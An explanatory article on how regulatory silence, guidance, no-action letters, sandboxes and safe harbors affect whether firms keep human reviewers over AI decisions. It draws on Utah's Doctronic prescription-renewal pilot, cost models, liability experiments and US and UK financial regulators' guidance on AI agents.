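# Regulatory silence, safe harbors and the spread of AI autonomy

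## What are regulatory silence, safe harbors and sandboxes?

Regulatory silence occurs when a regulator with authority over a practice has not said whether or how its rules apply to it. Governments can end that silence, or lift the rule in question, in several ways. A safe harbor protects a firm from liability or penalties for certain conduct if the firm meets stated conditions. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product under supervision for a limited time, sometimes exempt from a rule that would otherwise apply. Most of these instruments come from finance and medicine and predate today's artificial intelligence (AI). They matter for AI because software can now make decisions that only a person used to make, and a firm that owns such software has to decide whether to keep the person.

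When a patient on blood-pressure tablets asks for another 90 days' supply, software can confirm who the patient is, look up the existing prescription, ask about side effects and other medicines, and conclude that a renewal is appropriate. A doctor could enter this process at several points. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) uses all of them, and covers a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions in that state. Under the terms signed in October 2025, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it (prior review). For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal after it has gone out (after-the-fact review). From then on, physicians check a monthly sample of 5 to 10% of renewals. In every phase, the software also refers cases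 it cannot settle, such as those with conflicting information or signs of a complication, to a physician, who decides them.

These arrangements catch different mistakes. Only prior review can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the drug. Checking a 5% sample will miss a one-off error 19 times out of 20, though it should catch an error that keeps recurring. Exception handling sends a doctor only the cases the software flags as exceptional, so it misses errors in cases the software treats as routine. Under prior review the software is decision support, meaning that it recommends and a human decides. Under the other arrangements the software's decision takes effect without human approval, at least in ordinary cases.

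### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Regulatory silence gives a firm nothing to rely on. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*, a firm may ask staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, how they would treat a planned activity. The staff may decline to answer, and their failure to respond "does not constitute approval of the request". When a regulator has been silent, a firm may first learn its position from an enforcement action.

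Doctronic operates under some federal silence. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI that directly affects medical care, and that some experts think Doctronic's product now does. The company's executives regard their product as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, which leaves open whether Doctronic needs authorization.

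Guidance is an agency's published interpretation of its own rules. Anyone can use it to plan, but it gives no legal protection. FDA says its guidance documents represent its "current thinking" on a topic, create no rights, and don't bind the agency or the public. Under FDA's policy, a company can take another approach if it satisfies the law. A court can interpret the law differently, and the agency can revise or withdraw the document.

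Under enforcement discretion, an agency chooses not to enforce a rule that it says applies. FDA publishes examples of software functions that may meet the legal definition of a medical device but for which it does not enforce the requirements, because they pose lower risk to the public. Every company whose product fits the description benefits without applying. Agencies often announce enforcement discretion in guidance documents, as FDA does in *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), so it is easy to confuse with guidance, which interprets a rule. Enforcement discretion leaves the rule in place, and the agency tells companies that it does not plan to act on it. Other agencies and private plaintiffs have made no such promise, and the agency can change its mind.

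In a CFTC no-action letter, the staff of a division tell an applicant that they will not recommend enforcement if it goes ahead with the activity it has described. Only that applicant may rely on the letter, and it binds only the division that issued it, so the commission itself can still act. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sometimes let other parties rely on a letter if their facts are substantially similar, according to SEC's *No Action Letters*, but the staff reserve the right to change their position later. Neither kind of letter binds other agencies or customers who might sue.

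CFTC staff will not answer a request for a letter if it is made on behalf of an unidentified person or concerns a hypothetical case, and they will not normally approve something the firm has already done. The applicant must certify its facts, cite the legal authority against it, and report any material change. A firm that suspects the answer will be "no" therefore has a reason not to ask, which is one way regulatory silence continues.

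The CFTC also issues exemptive letters, which are closer to waivers. When the commission has the power to exempt a firm from a rule and has delegated that power to staff, an exemptive letter binds the whole commission. Unlike a no-action letter, it changes whether the rule applies to the recipient.

Sandboxes usually combine regulatory relief with supervision. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) defines a sandbox as a supervised space where companies test an innovation in real-world conditions before it goes on the market. In September 2026, the European Commission proposed common, non-binding principles for sandboxes. Utah's version is based on the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (Utah Code, 2024), as amended in 2026. The state's AI office signs an agreement with one company and the head of the agency that regulates the field. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can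 be extended at most twice, by 12 months each time. The office may end it at any time for any reason.

The Doctronic agreement shows how narrow such relief can be. Only the state's licensing division gives up anything. It agrees not to enforce the rules on unlicensed practice for the renewals the agreement describes, and it extends similar protection to the physician whose name appears on them, if that physician has no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the relief covers only state administrative enforcement, that patients keep their malpractice remedies, and that the FDA's authority is unchanged. Participating companies must insure themselves or buy malpractice cover for errors by the AI. When an agreement ends, the old rule applies again.

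A statutory safe harbor is the strongest of these instruments because a legislature enacts it and can bind agencies and courts alike. It covers anyone who meets its conditions and lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. A familiar American case is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, under which a website that hosts users' uploads avoids damages for their copyright infringement if, among other conditions, it removes the material after a proper notice. That shield works against private plaintiffs, which no letter from agency staff can do. Congress can also take a product out of a regulator's reach altogether. It did so for some medical software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* notes that the agency then revised its device classifications to conform. (Agencies write safe harbors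 into their own regulations too. Those are weaker, since the agency can repeal them and cannot usually switch off a patient's right to sue.)

This ranking is by legal force, not by how many companies each measure covers. A waiver gives one company stronger legal protection than enforcement discretion would, but enforcement discretion may quickly cover a whole industry.

### Two claims and two defaults

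People who discuss AI oversight often claim that regulatory silence keeps humans in place, because a firm that cannot tell whether a regulator will object pays for a human reviewer as insurance. They also often claim that explicit permission removes humans faster. Officials sometimes come close to making this second claim. TechBuzz News (2026) quoted Margaret Woolley Busse, the head of Utah's commerce department, as saying that the state's AI office "provides the certainty necessary" for companies like Doctronic.

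The second claim could be false even if the first is true. A firm might keep its reviewer because it fears both the regulator and a malpractice suit, and a letter from the regulator would remove only one of those reasons. Permission may also require a reviewer. In Utah, doctors were still reviewing every refill order about six months after the launch, Perrone reported in July 2026.

Both claims depend on what the law requires if nobody does anything new. Under a restrictive default, the law forbids acting without a human, or makes it risky, until someone grants permission. For example, US state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Under a permissive default, the law allows a firm to act without a human until someone makes a new rule. For example, no general US rule requires a loan officer to approve an unsecured personal loan, and the lender owes the applicant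 the same fair-lending duties whether a person or a program makes the decision.

Where the default is restrictive, the effects of a prohibition are easily mistaken for the effects of silence. A doctor signs prescriptions because the law requires a licensed prescriber, and clear guidance restating that requirement would not remove the doctor. So if Doctronic's physicians do step back, it will be mostly because Utah lifted a ban, which would support the claim about permission but show much less about uncertainty. Utah's statute provides for both exemptions and clarifications. A "regulatory mitigation agreement" lets a company deploy AI despite a rule that would otherwise prevent it, while a "joint interpretation agreement" only clarifies how an existing provision applies. The second kind would better test the claim about silence because it would remove doubt without changing the law, though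 it might confirm that the law requires a human.

Where anything not prohibited is allowed, silence may have the opposite effect. The lender can remove the loan officer without permission, and when the regulator does address the issue, it may well ask for more human involvement.

### What to count

Testing either claim requires a measure that changes as humans stop taking part in decisions. The most direct candidate is the automated share, the percentage of decisions that take effect without any human acting on them. A human check made a week after a decision takes effect does not lower the share.

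Early data from Utah show why the definition needs care. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. A physician also reviewed every recommended renewal before it went out, so the automated share was zero, not 72%.

Suppose that the software receives 1,000 requests a month and goes on escalating 28% of them. The arrangements in the Doctronic agreement would then give these figures:

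| Arrangement | Cases a physician handles before the decision takes effect | Cases a physician checks afterwards | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every case | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| After-the-fact review of every renewal | 280 | 720 | 72% |
| After-the-fact review of a 5–10% sample | 280 | 36–72 | 72% |

Moving from the first row to the second shifts most decisions to the software, but physicians still review 1,000 cases. Moving from the second row to the third cuts their caseload by about two-thirds, to between 316 and 352, while the automated share stays the same. The automated share therefore measures autonomy, but estimating labor costs also requires the physicians' caseload.

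Utah's agreement requires monthly counts of the requests that the software accepted, the requests it denied, and how many of each a physician reviewed. These counts are nearly enough to calculate the share, but an analyst also has to know which phase each case belonged to. The count of reviewed cases includes after-the-fact reviews, so subtracting it from the total would give zero for the second row of the table, when the right answer is 72%. The share also counts a physician who clicks "approve" in two seconds the same as one who reads the file. It can rise merely because a company has started accepting easier cases, so comparisons over time should hold the type of request fixed.

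Few studies of these instruments measure human oversight. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, is among the more careful evaluations of a sandbox. It uses data from 2014 to 2019 to compare British financial technology firms that entered the UK regulator's sandbox with similar firms that did not. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They also had higher survival rates and more patents. Studies of medical devices tend to measure the months to approval instead. These outcomes are easier to study because outsiders can collect records of funding rounds and approval dates, while usually only the firm knows when a loan officer stops looking at applications. But such results don't reliably show what happens to human oversight, because a start-up with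 15% more capital can spend the money on automating its reviewers' work or on hiring more reviewers.

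## Why would a firm keep a human reviewer when the rules are unclear?

A firm whose software can make a decision alone has to weigh the cost of a human reviewer against the risks of not having one. One risk is ordinary error, which the firm can estimate from its own records. The other is legal trouble, which is much harder to estimate when regulators are silent. A small cost model separates the two risks.

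### The cost of one decision

Take a lender whose staff approve every loan decision its software makes. If the lender ends this prior review, it saves the cost of a review, c, on each decision. In exchange it takes on up to three costs:

- dL, the cost of extra errors. Here d is the added error rate without a reviewer, and L is what the lender loses per error in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers.
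- qF, the legal risk. Here q is the chance that a regulator or court later rules that the lender needed a human, and F is the penalty for each decision it made without one.
- r, the cost per decision of complying with a permission, if the lender uses one. The online lender Upstart, for instance, took on reporting duties with its no-action letter.

The lender drops the reviewer when c > dL + qF + r.

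Suppose that a review costs $4, that errors rise by 0.2 percentage points without it, and that an error costs $1,000. The extra errors then cost $2 per decision, which leaves $2 to cover everything else. Suppose also that the penalty is $50 per decision. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| Legal position | dL | qF | r | Cost of dropping the reviewer | Does the $4 reviewer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
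| Silence, restrictive default (q = 10%) | $2 | $5 | $0 | $7 | Yes |
| Safe harbor without conditions (q = 0) | $2 | $0 | $0 | $2 | No |
| Safe harbor with costly conditions (q = 0) | $2 | $0 | $3 | $5 | Yes |
| Silence, permissive default (q = 1%) | $2 | $0.50 | $0 | $2.50 | No |

The reviewer catches the same errors in every row, and only the law differs. With these numbers, the lender keeps the reviewer whenever q is above 4%, so even an unlikely adverse ruling can justify the reviewer. The result depends just as much on F, the penalty per decision. A penalty of $50 per decision comes to $5 million if the regulator objects after 100,000 loans. A lender that expected only $10 per decision would drop the reviewer even at q = 10%.

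A firm can also ignore a safe harbor. Under the permissive default, the legal risk costs 50 cents per decision, so no lender would pay $3 to remove it. A safe harbor can matter only where complying with it costs less than the risk it removes.

The quantity q should count only the risk that the reviewer removes. If the lender thinks it has a 10% chance of a penalty without a reviewer and 8% with one, because the regulator may dislike its software either way, the reviewer provides only $1 of legal protection, so the lender drops the reviewer. L counts only the lender's own losses. If customers bear part of the harm and never sue, the lender may drop a reviewer who would be worth keeping if customers' losses were counted too.

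In the model, the effect of silence also depends on what the regulator would otherwise have said. Under silence with q = 10%, a firm keeps any reviewer who costs less than $7 per decision. Clear permission would lower that figure to $2, and a clear, fully enforced ban would raise it to $52. Silence therefore leads a firm to keep $4 reviews that it would drop if it had permission, and to drop $10 reviews that it would keep under a ban. People who say that unclear rules keep humans in place are usually assuming that the regulator would otherwise have given permission.

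### When doubt leads to more care, and when to less

So far the lender has had two choices, but it could also review some of its decisions. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) models this kind of choice, in which a firm decides how careful to be before it knows how much care a court will require. Their *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) develops the argument further.

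In their model, uncertainty has two opposing effects on how careful the firm is. Extra care reduces the harm the firm does, but the firm pays for that harm only if a court holds it liable, so the chance of escaping liability weakens its reason to be careful. Extra care also makes the court less likely to hold the firm liable at all, which gives it a reason to take more care than would be best for society. Either effect can be larger, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

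A lender making 1,000 loan decisions illustrates the argument. It reviews the riskiest cases first, at $4 each. If a court finds that it reviewed too few, the lender pays for all the harm its reviews didn't prevent. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions would prevent $2,000 of harm, or $2 per decision, as before. The table compares two kinds of doubt about the rules. In the steep case, more reviewing sharply lowers the chance of liability, while in the flat case it lowers it only slightly.

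| Share reviewed | Review cost | Remaining harm | Chance of liability (steep) | Lender's expected cost (steep) | Chance of liability (flat) | Lender's expected cost (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $5,000 | 90% | $4,500 | 40% | $2,000 |
| 25% | $1,000 | $3,600 | 50% | $2,800 | 35% | $2,260 |
| 50% | $2,000 | $3,200 | 15% | $2,480 | 30% | $2,960 |
| 100% | $4,000 | $3,000 | 0% | $4,000 | 20% | $4,600 |

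Reviewing a quarter of the cases is best for society because it gives the lowest total of review cost and remaining harm ($4,600). In the steep case the lender reviews half, because the second $1,000 of reviewing cuts its chance of liability from 50% to 15%. In the flat case it reviews nothing, because its liability is uncertain however much it reviews, and reviewing reduces the risk only a little.

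Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, concluded that the usual result is excessive care, unless decision-makers' views vary a great deal. Calfee and Craswell also showed that risk aversion makes a firm more cautious still. Both findings support the idea that regulatory silence leads firms to keep human reviewers. But views could plausibly vary widely on a new technology that no court has ruled on, and in that case the theory allows for too little care.

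The result also depends on how courts calculate damages. Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady, two legal scholars whose reply Schwartz describes, assumed that a careless firm pays only for harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, a cricket club that builds its fence too low owes nothing for a ball that would have cleared a proper fence too. Under this rule, uncertainty never causes excessive care. In the steep case above, the lender's expected cost would be $1,490 with no reviews, $1,230 with a quarter and $2,030 with half, so it would choose a quarter, which is also best for society. Schwartz thought that courts often ignore this limit on damages when they can't easily tell what proper care would have prevented. It is probably hard to tell whether a tired loan officer would have caught a particular software error, so firms have some reason to expect the harsher rule.

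If partial review is impossible, uncertainty can only weaken compliance. Schwartz explains that when a firm can only obey or disobey, disobeying becomes more attractive both because the firm might be punished even if it obeys and because it might escape punishment if it disobeys. The firm with $10 reviews is in this position, and it would have complied with a clear ban.

Firms' complaints about unclear rules don't show that those rules make firms more careful. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a firm may respond to greater uncertainty by slightly raising or lowering its compliance effort, but is hurt either way because the regulator is more likely to disapprove of its conduct. This harm arises when enforcement is targeted, which their 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog defines as a higher chance of enforcement for larger departures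 from the law. It would explain why large companies lobby for clarity and accept less favorable rules to get it. A bank that asks its regulator for guidance on AI may be harmed by the regulator's silence without employing any extra reviewers.

Some legal uncertainty may be useful. In *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) point out that a single clear standard leads firms with very different costs to take the same level of care. When firms are unsure where the line is, those with lower costs of care take more and the others take less, which can be better for society than uniform care. For AI oversight, regulatory silence might produce a mixture of full review, sampling and no review, whereas a clear rule would lead firms to adopt the same one of these.

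These arguments are all theoretical. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that nobody had evidence of how often courts err or how firms respond, and that the analysis had not yet produced useful predictions.

### What a clear rule changes

A regulator that ends its silence can issue a precise rule or a more general standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. A rule such as "a loan officer must sign every refusal" has its content before anyone acts, whereas a standard such as "adequate oversight" gets its content afterwards, when a court decides what it required. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more for firms to interpret and for courts to apply. Where firms can cheaply find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard.

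This favors rules for conduct that recurs often, because the regulator pays to draft the rule once and many firms save on legal advice. Software that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times a day is therefore well suited to rules, although a rule about fast-changing technology may need frequent rewriting. Kaplow also treats a rule's timing and its level of detail as separate questions. A rule can be complex, so a regulator could allow automated approval of small loans, require a human for large ones, and define both categories clearly.

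In the cost model, a clear rule moves q towards 0 or towards 100%. Firms then do what the regulator wants more reliably, and they remove human reviewers only if the regulator wants them to. A vague standard may leave q about where it was when the regulator was silent.

### The value of waiting

The cost model treats each decision separately, but closing a review department is one large step that is expensive to reverse. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the theory of such steps well known in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the idea with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year, forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, building now is worth $300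 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, because the firm avoids a loss if the price falls.

Closing something down can be an investment in the same sense. Dixit and Pindyck note in *The Options Approach to Capital Investment*, a 1995 article, that a company leaving a money-losing business spends money first, on severance pay for example, and collects the benefit later. Suppose a bank would have to spend $10 million to dismantle its review department and would then save $3 million a year for the six years the software will last. There is a 50% chance that after the first year the regulator will say that the bank needs human reviewers. Ignoring interest, the bank's choices look like this:

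| Choice | If the regulator allows it | If the regulator forbids it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismantle now | 6 × 3 − 10 = 8 | 3 − 10 = −7 | 0.5 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 5 × 3 − 10 = 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Dismantling human review now would make the bank money on average, but waiting for an answer would make it $2 million more. By waiting, the bank gives up $3 million of savings if the change is allowed and avoids a $7 million loss if it is prohibited. It would therefore wait whenever the chance of prohibition is above 30%, even though dismantling now is better than never dismantling until that chance passes about 53%.

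This reasoning assumes that an answer is coming. If the regulator will instead react only once a bank has acted, a bank that waits a year learns nothing. It then faces the same gamble with only five years of savings left, worth −$1 million on average, so it does better to act at once. Silence that firms expect to end soon should therefore delay automation more than silence they expect to last, and a regulator that announces forthcoming guidance may slow firms down until it publishes. If one bank's enforcement case would settle the matter for all of them, each has a reason to let another go first. Competition weakens the incentive to wait because, as Pindyck notes, a firm may have to invest quickly to keep a rival out.

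Waiting also loses its value if the bank can reverse course cheaply. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, by Dixit, Pindyck, Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly, shows that firms have more incentive to make an investment if they can undo it. In the example, the bank would act now if it could recover more than $4 million of its $10 million after a prohibition. Pindyck lists the costs of hiring, training and firing among the reasons spending on workers is partly irreversible. A bank that contracts out its reviewing can probably restart it more easily than one that has dismissed experienced underwriters.

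Permission has to last for the same reason. Pindyck argued that stable, credible government policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. Even a fully extended Utah agreement lasts only three years. The bank would save $9 million in that time, less than the $10 million it spent, so it would keep its review department unless it expected a permanent change in the law. A start-up that never had a review department has no such cost to recover, so short permissions should suit it better than they suit the bank.

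The theory implies that uncertainty reduces investment, but Pindyck acknowledged in 1990 that economists did not know by how much.

### Liability when a doctor is the reviewer

In medicine the reviewer faces legal risk too. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) considers a doctor who receives treatment advice from an AI system. Malpractice law protects doctors who provide standard care, but a doctor who follows AI advice to depart from that standard may be liable if the patient is injured. According to MedTech Dive's summary of the argument, doctors may therefore use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and patients lose the benefit when the AI's advice is better than the doctor's own plan.

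*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors think this way. A total of 2,060 US adults completed the online experiment in March 2020. The researchers excluded about a third, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, and analyzed the remaining 1,356. Including everyone did not change the results. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, with higher ratings implying less risk of liability.

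Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The average ratings were:

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
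|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| High dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The two middle rows bear most directly on the argument of Price and colleagues. If jurors cared only about standard care, they would favor the doctor who refused the unusual dose. In 2020 participants slightly favored the doctor who followed the AI, and in each later sample the two doctors' ratings were statistically equivalent. Every group also rated rejecting the AI's standard advice as less reasonable than accepting it. Participants seem to consider both customary care and the AI's recommendation.

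The penalty for overruling standard advice may be shrinking. Among US adults, the gap between the top and bottom rows fell from 1.90 points to 0.71, though the two surveys worded the question somewhat differently. Both experiments used a single story and left out the opposing expert witnesses of an American trial. A doctor made the final decision in all four versions, so neither experiment shows how jurors would treat a company whose software acted alone.

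The findings suggest that a human reviewer has a legal reason to approve routine AI advice. Most of this advice, such as renewing a stable prescription, is standard care, and a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong is in the worst position of the four. A reviewer who almost always approves catches few errors, so d in the cost model is close to zero and the firm spends its $4 mostly on legal protection.

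In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, one psychiatrist expected a doctor who trusted the machine to be held responsible for a patient's suicide. If courts agree, the reviewing doctor bears losses that would otherwise fall on the company. Removing the doctor would then cost the company more than dL, because it would also become liable for errors the doctor now misses.

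### As the software improves

Better software makes fewer errors that a reviewer would have caught, so dL falls. Nothing in the cost model makes qF fall with it. With the other numbers unchanged (a $4 review, q = 10% and F = $50), the lender's position changes as follows:

| Added error rate without a reviewer | dL | Cost of dropping the reviewer under silence | Cost with a free safe harbor | Cost with a safe harbor at r = $3 |
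|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $15 | $10 | $13 |
| 0.2% | $2 | $7 | $2 | $5 |
| 0.02% | $0.20 | $5.20 | $0.20 | $3.20 |

If dropping the reviewer adds errors in 1% of cases, the firm keeps the reviewer whatever the regulator does, because the errors alone cost more than the review. At 0.2%, the firm drops the reviewer if the safe harbor is free but not if it is costly. At 0.02%, the firm drops the reviewer under either safe harbor but keeps the reviewer if the regulator is silent. Under silence, legal risk makes up a third of the cost of dropping the reviewer at the 1% error rate and 96% at the 0.02% rate.

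The model therefore predicts that permission will matter more as AI becomes more capable, but that many firms will not need it. With q at 5% instead of 10%, the fall in errors from 0.2% to 0.02% cuts the cost of dropping the reviewer from $4.50 to $2.70, and the firm drops the reviewer without any action by the regulator. Increasingly, the firms that keep reviewers will be those whose legal risk is greater than the cost of the review.

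That prediction assumes q and F stay fixed, but they may change. A regulator that sees fewer errors may object less often. Tobia and colleagues expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to strengthen as AI use becomes more common, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what is usual. Price and colleagues think AI may eventually become part of standard care. A hospital could then face legal risk for letting a doctor overrule the software, and q would become a reason to remove the reviewer.

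## Is unclear guidance what keeps humans in the loop in finance?

Banks and brokers often cite unclear rules as a reason to go slowly with AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little or no human input. American and British regulators wrote a good deal about them between late 2025 and late 2026, but much of it asks firms to think about human oversight and leaves them to decide how much they need. Many firms have deployed agents anyway. Unclear rules may have slowed some of them down, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

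### What American regulators have told firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers. Its *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* for 2026 (2025) lists the risks of AI agents, beginning with agents that act "without human validation and approval". FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but it doesn't specify which actions need a person's approval. Its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and Rule 3110 requires every firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. This requirement is a standard of the kind Kaplow described, so a broker may learn what the rule required only after something has gone wrong.

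The law firm DLA Piper (2025) read this to mean that FINRA expects "at least some level of human oversight", modified quality-control testing, or both. A broker who follows that reading may keep a human reviewer because of what FINRA published rather than what it left out. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's Greg Ruppert later described six types of agent that brokers were starting to explore, including some that execute trades with varying levels of human oversight. He added that the post created no new requirements or interpretations, so brokers learned what their competitors were trying but not whether FINRA would accept it.

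Bank regulation offers a clearer case of silence. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to the national banks it supervises, repeats the exclusion and announces plans for a request for information on how banks use AI.

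This exclusion is fairly narrow. The guidance still covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a conventional credit-scoring model, so it applies to much automated lending. However, a bank that gives loan processing to an agent must choose its own controls. Examiners won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. An opinion piece in American Banker complained that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about agents alone. Stanley (2026) argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must manage the risks even if regulators think the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance.

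Meanwhile, Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine examination and pressing banks on uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. They had not required any specific practice. When a bank has to explain how it controls an agent, the easiest answer is that a person approves each action, so examiners' questions alone may lead some banks to keep human reviewers.

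Examiners later received written guides. In September, Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, document lists and risk tiers. In November, the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the federal government's new term for AI.

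The OCC's framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, from a human on the loop, who watches the system run and can step in. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the right level of involvement may depend on the consequences of an error, how easily the bank can reverse it, how autonomous the system is and how many actions it takes. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents.

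The framework sets no requirements for banks, but a bank could cite it to defend dropping prior review of small, reversible actions. An examiner could also cite it when asking why nobody reviews large ones. Clear guidance like this may therefore lead banks to remove some human reviewers and add others.

### What British regulators have told firms

Britain has mostly applied existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for a "wait-and-see" approach. The committee asked the FCA, which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm.

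The committee worried that firms were adopting AI faster than regulators were protecting the public. Firms that complain about unclear rules say nearly the opposite, that a lack of guidance holds adoption back. Both could be right about different firms, since regulators' silence can deter a cautious bank while leaving a bolder one free to go ahead.

In June the FCA published the Mills Review, by its executive director Sheldon Mills. Banking Dive reported that Mills found AI is moving from recommending actions to taking them, which shifts the danger from harm within a single firm toward harm across the financial system. He wants the FCA to monitor that shift and adapt its rules, and described its central challenge as balancing "enabling delegation and managing autonomy".

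A month later, the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) concluded instead, after talks with firms, regulators and trade bodies, that regulatory support existed but firms had trouble finding and applying it. Guidance was scattered across several sources, sandbox places were limited, and smaller firms struggled most. Firms also wanted practical explanations of how broad principles apply to AI. The government did find a gap in the law on payments made by AI agents, because existing frameworks do not make clear enough who is responsible when several agents and companies handle one transaction.

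The FCA addressed some of this in the autumn. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on October 19, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and its testing schemes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carried a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, described the examples as meant to help firms apply the existing framework. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on November 24.

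*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA worries most about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed and scale. Firms have to identify which of these activities need authorization. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also wants clear limits on what agents can do. Like the OCC's framework, this guidance gives firms more direction, but much of it concerns keeping control of agents rather than permission to give it up.

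### How much of finance runs without a human

The best-known figure comes from a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024. About 120 firms responded, and 75% of them were using AI. Just over half of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. These numbers predate the spread of agents, so they are out of date. The two regulators had a new survey under way in July 2026, according to the UK government.

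Even in 2024, the 2% was a share of AI uses, not of decisions, so it did not measure the automated share. Suppose a bank has 50 uses of AI. One is a fraud filter that clears a million card payments a day by itself, and the other 49 help staff with a total of 10,000 decisions a day. Then 2% of the bank's AI uses are fully autonomous, but its automated share is 99%.

Adoption figures also depend on which firms are surveyed. A government survey from early 2025 found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 75% of the firms that answered the regulators. Across the economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted AI, so a sample with more small firms will give a lower figure.

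A newer figure suggests that autonomy has spread. Banking Dive cited a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That means about 58% of all the firms gave agents autonomy. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier 2%, because it counts firms instead of uses, and "autonomy" might mean anything from sorting emails to approving loans. Still, more than half of the firms had let agents act with some independence before the OCC and the FCA published their autumn guidance. This seems inconsistent with the idea that regulatory silence stops firms from using autonomous AI, although they might have gone further with permission.

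### What firms say holds them back

In the 2024 survey, firms named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI, and the safety, security and robustness of the models as the largest non-regulatory one. Neither answer suggests that regulatory silence is the main constraint, because data protection law is written down, and a firm that doubts its model's robustness has a reason to keep a human reviewer whatever the regulator says.

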